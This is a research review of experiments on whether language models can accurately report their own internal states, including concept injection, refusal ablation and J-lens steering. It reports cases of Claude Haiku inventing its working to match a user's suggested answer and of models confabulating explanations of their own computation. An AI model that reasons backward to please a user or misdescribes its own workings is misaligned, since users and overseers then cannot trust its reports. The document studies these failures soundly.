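The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports against this kind of scepticism. They held that people report reliably when they say aloud what they are attending to as they work through a problem, and much less reliably when asked afterwards to explain why they did something. Dehaene and colleagues cite them for the view that human introspection is genuine but mostly limited to slow, step-by-step calculations. Similarly, in Siegler's computer model of the children, a strategy becomes reportable only once its use has built up enough activation. Strategies that take longer to carry out reach that level sooner, so a two-second shortcut is easy to miss.

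Haiku adds quickly, producing "95" without writing out any steps, and the user asks about the method only afterwards. On Ericsson and Simon's view, we should expect a poor report even from a person in this position. A model that writes out its working before it answers would be a better comparison.

Dalton had Olmo-3 write out its working for sums of up to six digits, then blocked the model's attention to particular steps and measured how much its later predictions shifted. In the final version of the model, steps that mentioned a carry mattered more than randomly chosen steps of the same kind. They mattered less in the earliest version, before the later stages of post-training. The final version also wrote more useful working, since all three versions that Dalton compared answered more accurately when they read its steps than when they read the others'.

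When such a model writes that it is carrying a 1, the statement can be true in a way that Haiku's was not, because the written 1 helps determine what comes next. But the model creates a new state by writing the carry, as the blindsight patient does by guessing, and this doesn't reveal what the network does within a single forward pass. Dalton also found that one version of the model was about as sensitive to its carry steps as the final version, but its accuracy didn't improve as much, so a step can influence the answer without improving it.

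A model's written working can also misrepresent how it got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku changed its working each time to reach them. Haiku can compute the square root of 64, and when the problem used that instead, it got 8 for the root whatever answer the user suggested. A reader could not tell from the form of the working whether Haiku had computed a value or worked backwards from the user's answer.

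### Do newer models still describe carrying?

The forum essay *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience*, which discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models of late 2025, says that the latest Claude models still claim to carry ones when asked how they added two numbers. This is informal evidence that the explanation has persisted. It is harder to say whether the explanation still differs from how the models add, because the essay does not trace their computation, and a newer model could in principle have come to use the method it describes. The essay also suggests that a model, like the people in the human studies, may be right about a state it is in but invent the reasons for it.

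Dalton's work is more recent but doesn't repeat the comparison either, because Dalton never asked Olmo-3 to explain an answer it had given without showing its working. Repeating the comparison properly would require tracing how a model computes a sum and asking the same model how it did that sum.

### Training a model to explain itself

If models misdescribe their methods because they learned to explain by imitation, training them on accurate explanations might help. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict, in words, the results of two kinds of experiment. In the first, they took a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of the network's activity with activity from the same sentence about Rome, and recorded whether the next word changed and to what. In the second, they added a hint such as "Hint: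 A" to a multiple-choice question and recorded whether removing it changed the model's answer.

Li and colleagues compared how well three models explained Qwen3-8B: a copy of Qwen3-8B trained to explain the original, a different model with the same training, and Qwen3-8B without that training. Each model's score is how often it got the whole explanation right.

| Model giving the explanation | Replaced activity | Removed hint |
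|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B described its own workings very poorly. It reported that a hint made a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that hints did in about half. Training greatly improved its descriptions, which shows that the original failure wasn't a fixed limit on what such a network can describe.

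Much of that improvement required no special access, however, because Llama learned to predict Qwen's behaviour fairly well from outside. The best evidence for access is the gap between the two trained models, which is about 10 percentage points for replaced activity and 25 for hints. Even this gap may depend more on how similar the explainer is to the model it explains than on whether they are the same model. In a third task, describing what individual features respond to, close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B explained its features about as well as it did, while a much larger Llama did no better. Li and colleagues suggest that an explainer does well when its activations resemble those of the model it explains. They also point out that their trained copy describes the original network, not the slightly different one that training produced, so it explains itself only in a loose sense.

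They did not include arithmetic. Someone could easily train a model to say that it estimates the size of a sum and looks up the last digit, but the model might repeat this as mechanically as Haiku repeats the school method. To show that the new account depended on how the model adds, researchers would have to disable the last-digit pathway, or get the model to add in some other way, and find that its explanation changed to match.

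## Can a model notice and name a state injected into it?

A model's report about its own state is hard to check when nobody knows exactly what that state is. Concept injection avoids this problem by inserting a known state. An experimenter adds the activation pattern for a concept, such as bread, to a model while it is running and asks whether it notices anything. If the model mentions bread when the pattern is present and not otherwise, the pattern must be among the causes of its report.

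Lindsey (2026) ran this test on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published online in October 2025. Several groups have since repeated it on open-weight models. They mostly agree that some models can tell when something has happened to them, but disagree about what the models are responding to and whether they can identify the injected thought.

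### Adding a concept to a running model

To make the pattern for bread, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activation at one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activation for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". The difference is a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly represents what distinguishes bread from the other words. To inject it, he changed the activation *h* at the same layer to *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. He did this at every position from just before the question to the end of the reply.

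The prompt told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half of the trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. Another Claude model graded the replies. A reply succeeded if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed to detect a thought before mentioning that concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. That rate comes from the injection strength and layer that worked best, with the layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, none of the Claude models then in public use claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. In some failed trials, the model simply denied detecting anything. In others, the concept still appeared in the response. For example, a model with "ocean" injected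 denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. At high strengths, the concept dominated the response and the model lost track of the question.

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own state as introspective if it meets four conditions:

1. Accuracy: the description is true.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, as clause 2 of the reportability criterion also requires.
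3. Internality: this causal influence does not pass through text the model has already written.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before or while it describes it, and does not merely turn the state into words.

The fourth condition requires more than the criterion does. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with the ordinary words "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because the stimulation has made that the most likely next word. On Lindsey's account, the model was not aware of the state until it finished the sentence. He doesn't claim to have shown directly that models meet the fourth condition. His indirect evidence is that answering a yes-or-no question takes a further step, because the model has to turn a tendency to say "bread" into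 a "yes".

A content report might not need such a representation. The driver who answers "the left turn after the bridge" is describing the road and needn't think about her own mind. An attitude report is more demanding, because to identify a thought as injected, a model has to distinguish it from a word it has just read or an ordinary association.

### Why the "yes" has to come first

A strong injection pushes a model's output towards the injected concept. Once the model has written "ocean" where it doesn't fit, it can infer from its own text that the concept was injected, as any other reader could. In one trial, which Lindsey did not accept as introspection, the model was injected with "amphitheaters" at a late layer. It denied noticing anything, used the word where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injection.

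When the output begins with "yes", the model has no such evidence yet. The drift doesn't easily explain the "yes" either, because a pattern for bread makes words like "bread" more likely and has no obvious link to the idea of tampering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relates this to the worry, which Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call causal bypassing, that an intervention may produce a correct report by a route that skips the state the report is about. Morris and Plunkett think detection is the strongest existing test against this.

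Naming the concept is much weaker evidence. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", up to the point where the concept should appear, and recorded the model's most likely next word. The model Nemotron gave the injected word in 93 of 99 cases, and Mamba-3 did so in 49 of 101. The injection clearly caused these answers. Injecting "lightning", for example, moved that word from 18,967th to first in Mamba-3's ranking of possible next words. But the experimenters had already said "yes" for the models, so the test can't show whether they would have noticed anything.

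Lindsey also checked whether Opus 4.1 might say "yes" only to get a chance to talk about bread. He told it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could bring up bread without saying "yes". It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Explaining the set-up mattered. When he only asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

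### Telling a thought from text

The vectors come from activations that a model produced while reading about a word, so an injection may just make the model hallucinate that the word is in its input. To test this, Lindsey showed models a sentence and injected an unrelated concept over only that sentence's words. He asked them either to say what word they thought of as they read the sentence or to copy the sentence.

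He scored the first answer by having another model pick the closest word to it from a list of ten, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. He counted the copy as correct only if it was exact. Every Claude model he tested did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So the injected concept had not replaced the sentence, and the wording of the request determined which of the two the model produced.

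In one respect, this is better evidence for a content report than the first experiment. The injection covered only the sentence, so it wasn't steering the model towards the word as it wrote its reply. The model had to retrieve the concept from earlier positions. But nobody asked the model whether the thought was injected, and it could succeed by giving whatever word the context most strongly suggested. The Opus models also did substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately. Lindsey treats the result as proof that the ability exists, without claiming that it is general. He finds the result fairly unsurprising, because different attention heads could retrieve the text and the more abstract concept.

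### A general push towards "yes"

Injection might simply make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no such effect when he asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". In a much smaller model, this effect fully explained the apparent detection of injected states.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Llama-3.1-8B over a sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. They compared its raw scores for "YES" and "NO" with its scores when nothing had been injected. By this measure, the model seemed to detect 97.3% of injections at the earliest layer and highest strength. But the same injections pushed it just as hard towards "YES" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift was 3.19 points for the detection question and 3.22 for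 questions like the one about breathing underwater. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength.

They then set tasks that a general push toward answering "yes" couldn't solve. In one, the model saw ten sentences and had to say which one had an injection. At the best setting it was right 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. It also picked the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both abilities depended on injecting in the first few layers and disappeared for injections at the middle of the network, perhaps because a later injection leaves too little processing to turn the disturbance into an answer. So a yes-or-no test can overstate what a model detects, but the same model may still be sensitive to a disturbance's location and strength.

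Larger models fall in between. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the original test on Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B, two of the largest open models. Injection rarely made either model say "yes" to plain factual questions, but it did so more often when the questions resembled the experiment. At one setting where Qwen was good at detecting injections, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed injected thoughts more often than either of these, so it seems to have some real sensitivity, but part of its measured detection rate is due to suggestibility.

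Lederman and Mahowald also described to Qwen a conversation with another model and asked whether that model had received an injection. At many layers, an injection into Qwen made it report one in the other model about as often as in itself. At other layers it reported injections in itself much more often, which they took as evidence of direct access in an earlier version of their paper. They lost confidence when they found that a prompt about Qwen itself also lowered the rate if it was as long as the prompt about the other model, so prompt length could explain most of the difference. With a shorter prompt, Qwen often still reported injections in itself more than in the other model, but the result was sensitive to small changes in wording.

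### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models they tested can notice that something has been injected, but guess what it is based on what is common. This is much as someone who feels a lump in her shoe may say "There's a stone in my shoe" before looking, because it's usually a stone.

The experiment covered 821 concepts across many layers and strengths, with over 60,000 trials on Qwen alone. Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable replies, depending on the layer, and named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for reporting an injection and 12.9% for naming the right concept. In trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama), neither model reported one.

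Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 3,542 times. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If a model had partial access to the injected concept, we might expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept, such as "violin" for "trumpet". Qwen's other wrong guesses leaned towards pleasant words for concrete things. Qwen may be falling back on a default, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. That doesn't explain Llama's guesses, because Llama hardly ever says "apple" when asked the same thing.

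Changes to the experiment also affected noticing and naming differently. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in the middle and later layers. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, whereas correct ones could take more than 40. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen usually names the right concept because the continuing injection eventually makes it produce the word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people notice a result and then make up an account of it.

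This difference matters for the reportability criterion. If the injected state has the content *bread*, a model that can say only that something is there has not reported that content. If the model adds "bread" because the injection is now forcing that word, the report is caused by the state and would change with it. This satisfies the wording of clause 2, but the report is closer to an involuntary utterance than to an answer. Claude Opus 4.1 may do better than Qwen, since its 20% figure counts only cases where it both detected the injected state and named it correctly. But Lindsey continued the injection throughout the reply, so the injection could have forced those names too.

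### What models deny by default

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed the opening of a conversation, then switched the injection off before asking the model whether it had detected one. The words of the opening were fixed in advance, so the model had no strange output to read. Since the injection had also ended, any effect had to come through attention to what the model had stored while processing the opening.

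Given a plain description of the experiment, the model almost always denied that a state had been injected, with a probability of "yes" of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how attention carries information forward from earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this description. A general shift toward answering "yes" can't alone explain the increase, because the answers now depended on whether there had been an injection.

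Other results count against the idea that the model needed to understand its own workings. Asking vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient also worked, and it worked best with the meaningless filler. The document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B, lowering its accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, from 75.2% to 37.9%. This is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model must have leaned towards "yes" more when there had been no injection than when there had been one.

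The researchers also examined the network's predictions at earlier layers using the logit lens, which treats an activation from an earlier layer as if it were the final one and converts it into probabilities for the next word. In the Qwen model, trials with and without an injection began to differ at around layer 48 of 64. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% by layers 58 to 62, but it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in the much larger models they studied.

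More surprisingly, these layers also held information about which concept had been injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. The numbering kept changing, so a tendency to say the concept's name wouldn't produce the right number. Under the best of their 24 prompts, the late-layer readings carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, compared with log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, for perfect identification. The researchers could recover "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

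This counts against a purely content-free account, but it is not yet a report of content, because the readings come from layers before the output and the information drops off again by the end. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection may leave traces without the model recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point, and their most informative readings came under a prompt where the model did no better than chance at reporting whether a state had been injected.

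Clause 1 requires only that a subject *can* report a state. Whether this includes a state that becomes reportable when someone adds a helpful document depends on whether the document removes an obstacle to an existing ability or creates the ability. Hess's question, for example, might have created an ability by leading his subjects to look at the pupils for the first time. Work on training suggests that the document removes an obstacle, at least for detection.

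Macar and colleagues found that learned refusal behavior was hiding much of what Gemma3-27B, a Google model, could detect. Post-trained models often deny having thoughts at all. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that produces refusals, the share of injections the model detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from none to 7.3%. The model both detected and correctly named 24.1% of concepts, up from 4.6%.

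Post-training also made the answers informative. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. The researchers then tested released versions of OLMo-3.1-32B from each stage of training. After training to imitate good replies, the model still gave many false alarms. Its answers first distinguished trials with an injected thought from those without one after preference training, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The topic of the replies hardly mattered, since the ability still appeared when the researchers left out any one topic.

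Gemma detected injections best when it answered as the Assistant. It still detected them, though less often, when the roles were reversed or missing. When the prompt presented the exchange as a story, it reported injected thoughts when there were none. So the ability isn't exclusive to the Assistant, but the character the model is playing affects how reliable its reports are.

### How a disturbance becomes an answer

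Macar and colleagues traced Gemma's answer to two groups of features. One group, which they call gates, promotes the answer "no" and is active when nothing unusual has happened. An injection activates features in the other group, the evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow a "yes". When the researchers reset the leading gates to the levels they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. With the gates still reset and the "yes" supplied by the researchers, the model still named the concept in 46.2% of cases, down from 57.7%, so the reset impaired detection much more than identification.

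There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and some respond to particular content. For example, features for geological terms respond to an injection of "granite". But the carriers converge on a common set of gates that allow or block a "no". This could explain how a network can have plenty of information about a concept and still produce a "yes" that contains none of it.

In September 2026, Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, looked for the parts of a model that produce its reports of where a concept was injected. They gave three smaller models a prompt with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or nowhere. The model had to answer with a label or "none", and only the first token of its reply counted. Averaged over several kinds of label, Gemma-3-12B named the right position 66% of the time, Qwen3-4B 54% and Llama-3.1-8B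 44%. These rates somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the researchers had first picked out the 300 concepts that worked best. Llama also had trouble answering "none" when nothing was injected. With digits in shuffled order as labels, it answered "none" in only 13% of those trials.

Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) in each model that influence whether it reports a position, and one or two in a later layer that influence which position it reports. They then gave the first group its outputs from an injection at one word and the second group its outputs from an injection at another. The models named the second group's word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's word in no more than 5%. Neither putting the concept words into the text without an injection nor injecting random patterns of the same size produced the same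 accuracy.

In Gemma3-27B, by contrast, Macar and colleagues found that detection relied mostly on MLP layers and little on attention. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. In the ten-word task, the model has to carry information from one word to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. Macar and colleagues injected at every position up to that point, so the model didn't have to carry information forward. Neither study found a general faculty for inspecting thoughts. Lindsey had suspected as much, and guessed that models might have several narrow circuits that developed for other purposes.

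### Injected, or merely unusual?

Injecting a state into a model also makes the trial odd. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the injection from the oddness by adding a third kind of trial. They left the activations unchanged and began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

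Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms, much as Claude had, when the only answers were "injection" and "no injection". But they also frequently described the obsessive prompt as an injection. Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did little better than chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The researchers conclude that the original test can't distinguish a model that monitors its own states from one that reacts to anything irregular. They don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach a model to tell injections from manipulated text.

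They also think even success on their harder test would not be enough. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever activation values grew too large. Its report would be accurate and caused by the alteration, but the program would have no representation of its own state as a state. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an anomaly can itself be introspection if the report is grounded and internal and does more than translate the disturbance directly into an answer. For the reportability criterion, the confusion between text and injection is the more damaging result, because a model that can't identify where a thought came from gives a poor attitude report, even if it is right that something is odd.

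The irregularity might simply be a rise in entropy. Adding a foreign pattern could leave the model less certain about what comes next, and it might say "yes" because of that uncertainty, without any access to the injected thought. Such a signal is plausible, since Asvin G. and Lindsey found that entropy in post-trained models depends on whose text they are reading and how surprising it is. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that injection made their model up to 26 percentage points more likely to say "yes" to questions it was already unsure about, such as whether snakes have eyelids, but barely changed its responses to questions with clear answers.

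There is some evidence against the idea that confusion triggers the reports. Macar and colleagues found a direction in Gemma's activations that partly separates the concepts it detects from those it misses. Under the logit lens, the end nearer the detected concepts corresponds to words like "facts" and "knowledge", and the other end to "confused" and "ambiguous". If confusion were triggering the reports, we'd expect the reverse. Giving the detected concepts a value along this direction typical of missed ones lowered detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, but swapping everything else about them instead lowered it almost as much, to 44.4%, so no single measure of confidence seems to fully explain detection.

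A model also couldn't use a general rise in entropy to identify which of ten sentences had the injection, although it might be able to use uncertainty tied to one position. A direct test would vary the injected concept while holding entropy fixed, and separately raise entropy without injecting anything. If the reports followed entropy in both cases, they would be based on the model's uncertainty, and the concept would affect them only by raising that uncertainty.

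### Training a model to notice

If models have the ability but rarely use it, training might make their reports reliable. *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) tested this on DeepSeek-7B, a small model that detected and named the injected concept in only 1 of 240 trials before training. Fonseca Rivera injected 40 concepts, each only at the last token of the prompt, and trained the model to reply that it detected a thought about that concept. An equal number of training examples had no injection, and for those the model learned to reply that it detected nothing.

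The trained model detected and named 17 of 20 new concepts (85%) at the injection strength that worked best. Its success rate across all four strengths was lower, at 70%, because stronger injections often made it repeat itself. It gave no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection, but these are weaker evidence than 60 independent trials would be, because they involve no concept and so largely repeat a few questions.

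Within the experiment, these reports are grounded, because the injection ended before the reply began, different concepts led to different answers, and the model could not have memorised answers for concepts absent from its training. Haiku's account of its addition, by contrast, seems to have come from textbooks. But the training rewarded the model for turning one particular kind of vector into a word, and Fonseca Rivera made all the vectors the same way. The model may have learned to decode such vectors without getting any better at reporting its other states. Fonseca Rivera does not claim to have shown metacognitive representation.

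One could test how far the ability extends by asking the trained model about a concept it had come to represent in the ordinary course of a task, then replacing that concept and asking again. If the model still gave the old answer, or said it detected nothing, its training would have produced grounded reports only of injections.

### Applying the three clauses

Clause 1 requires a report of *p*, the content of the state. Most of the evidence from the open models instead concerns reports that something unusual is present. A model can be right about that without being able to identify whether the thought was of bread or of volcanoes. Claude's performance with injected words and copied sentences, and the trained model's naming of new concepts, come closest to meeting the clause's requirement.

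Injection works well for testing clause 2 because the experimenter controls the state. Researchers still need to report the result separately for each part of a reply. If Qwen says that it detects an injected thought about an apple when the concept was "trumpet", its claim to detect something may be grounded even though "apple" is not. When Opus 4.1 added that an injected thought felt overly intense, Lindsey could not verify the description and warned that such details may be confabulation.

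There is hardly any evidence for clause 3. The experimenters ask whether there is a thought, where it is, how strong it is or what it is about, which are all questions about the injection itself. Choosing a number from a shuffled list takes a small extra step. A better test would ask for something that the injected concept doesn't directly suggest. If "bread" were injected, the answer "bakery" would prove little, because the injection makes related words more likely anyway. The number of letters in "bread" would be more informative, if the model gave it before writing the word.

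Even a model that passed all three clauses here would have passed them with a state that someone else put there. An injected concept doesn't arise from the conversation, and the model isn't using it to believe, remember or plan anything. It may also be much stronger than any naturally occurring state, which could make it easier to notice. But such states didn't occur in the model's original training, so it might fail to report an injected thought and still be able to report one of its own.

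Lindsey also studied states that models produced themselves. He asked them to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the pattern for that concept. The match was stronger than when he told them not to think about it. In Opus 4.1 the match faded by the last layer, so the model could represent aquariums without writing about them. However, he did not ask the models to report these states.

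## Which internal states can a model both report and reason with?

An experimenter can test clause 3 better by changing a state that the model forms for itself, such as an unspoken step in its reasoning, than by injecting one. The test is whether the model's reports and conclusions both change. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They first looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, then checked whether the model also reasons with them.

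### Finding what a model could say

If we slightly change one number in an activation at an early layer, the numbers in the last layer shift too, both at that point in the text and at later points. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, showing how fast each number in the later activation changes with each number in the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues computed Jacobians on 1,000 short passages of text and averaged them, which gave one table for each layer:

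*J*(ℓ) = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*) ]

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the last layer's activation at position *t*′. E is the average over passages, over positions *t*, and over every position *t*′ from *t* onwards. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and turn the result into a score for every token, as the model does with its real final activation. They call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation, on average, disposes the model to say now or later.

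The averaging is meant to separate what a model could say from what it is about to say. In any one passage, a state's effect depends on what the model is using it for. When a model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a state that represents *spider* should make "8" more likely as the next word. But few other passages are about legs, and across all of them the state makes the word "spider" more likely to come up at some point. The average keeps this general tendency and loses most of the effect specific to one question.

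Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose review appears in the same collection as Dehaene and Naccache's, gives another example. When a model reads the name "Michael Jordan", it retrieves the fact that he played basketball, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The J-lens can detect this because its average includes later positions. Nanda notes that versions limited to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens, which is equivalent to the J-lens without *J*(ℓ).

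Each token has its own direction at each layer. A model has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so adding together enough of these directions could produce any activation, including ones with nothing reportable in them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations they can build by adding together only a few directions, usually no more than 25. Any other activation has a J-space part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder.

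J-space accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. The readings make little sense in the first third of the network, and in the last few layers they mostly give the word the model is about to write, so the interesting states are in the layers between.

### Changing what a model reports

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens reading. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Similar swaps in 14 categories, such as countries and animals, reliably moved the new item up the model's ranking of possible answers.

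This evidence is weaker than it looks. A reading from a late layer just before the answer may show only the word the model is about to produce, and replacing that word would naturally change the output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish such a word from a thought the model is working with.

Their second test leaves a longer gap between the state and the report. They told the model that someone might have injected a thought, then started its reply with a claim that it had detected one. With no injection, the model's most likely next word was "elephant", which was also prominent in the J-lens reading while the model was still processing the question. When they added the direction for "lightning" throughout the question, the model named lightning instead. The same method worked for most of the 100 concepts they tried. The injection did not make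 the model say "lightning" anywhere else in its reply.

The model can therefore carry a concept through the conversation and name it only when the question requires it. The experimenters supplied the claim of detection, so the test doesn't show that the model noticed anything. It does suggest that a default guess, like Qwen's repeated "apple", could come from a state the model was already in and not only from a habit of speech.

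### Changing what a model concludes

Clause 3 requires the model to use a state in a task before putting it into words. The question about the web-spinning animal is a good test because the model answers "8" without writing "spider". J-lens readings from the middle layers show "spider", and when Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions with an unspoken step like this, similar swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

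Swapping the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the concept. If the spider direction instead contained a little of "8" and the ant direction a little of "6", swapping the animals would change the answer directly, and it should start to work at about the same depth as swapping the numbers.

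The researchers then tried the same swap on different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. This state therefore has several uses, unlike the supposed belief of Evans's rat, which has only one.

Across the full set of 192 trials, which used countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the matching answer first in 76, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. It worked best with countries. Most failures came in trials where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens reading, so the method may often have missed the state the model was using.

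### Which part of a concept matters?

A model's representation of a concept includes much more than its J-lens direction, and the swaps so far don't show whether the rest could have the same effects. To find out, Gurnee and colleagues needed representations that did not come from the J-lens. For the report test, they used Lindsey's method to extract the pattern for a concept. They split this pattern into a J-space part, which held a median of 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps with each.

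To test reasoning, they used 90 two-step questions. They represented each unspoken concept by averaging activations from prompts that hinted at it in different ways and asked different things about it. In these averages, the J-space part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers (report) | Matching answer comes first (two-step questions) |
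|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with re-entry blocked | 0% | 6% |

The two columns aren't directly comparable because success was easier in the report column, where the new item only had to reach the top five. In both columns, though, the small part accounts for most of the effect.

The 28% may overstate how well the model can reason with the remainder alone, because later layers could recognise the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space. To block this, the researchers held the concept's J-space directions at their levels from an undisturbed run. The remainder then changed only 6% of the answers, so most of its influence must have passed through the J-space.

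These results give some support to Stich's suspicion that report and reasoning share a mechanism, since both draw on representations of the same kind. But the two columns come from different tasks and different ways of representing a concept. A more convincing experiment would change one piece of information and test both report and reasoning on it.

### The same fact in two forms

Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never mentioned its language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a question about it. When asked for the language, the model said French. It named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, and gave the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the currency before the euro. Across eight passages, its answers matched the swapped-in language on essentially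 every trial.

But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when a French sentence had been inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about as often in these tasks as in the others, so finding a word there doesn't prove that the model is using it.

The Spanish passage was available to the model both when it continued the text and when it had to name the language. It continued in Spanish but answered "French" when naming the language. So although the model could have kept writing Spanish by imitating the passage, it must get the information in different ways for the two kinds of task.

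Claude seems to hold the same content in two states, like the linguist with her textbook rule and her stored one. The J-space state meets all three clauses for the content *this passage is in Spanish*. Whatever state keeps the continuation in Spanish seems to fail clause 2, because Claude's report changed while that state apparently didn't.

In other cases, the reportable state appears only when a task calls for it. The researchers gave the model a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word. The model's prediction fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens readings. When the passage came after a question about when its events took place, "past" appeared in the readings as the model read the same words. As with Hess's photographs, the question may have created the reportable state, so the model's correct answer about tense doesn't show that the state guiding its next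 word was reportable.

Report and control can also depend on different layers within the J-space. Dehaene and colleagues describe a test with a passage about croissants and the Louvre, in which the model had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the J-space's earlier working layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. Removing the direction from later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. The model seems to need the concept earlier to avoid saying a word than to say it, so a state that meets clause 1 at one layer may not satisfy clause 3.

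### What a model can do without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the words the model was most likely to output next, because removing those might only have stopped it from outputting its answer. With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and its scores for translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

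Other abilities hardly suffered. The model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. Strikingly, it could also still sort sentences into acceptable and unacceptable English, the ability Stich used as his original example.

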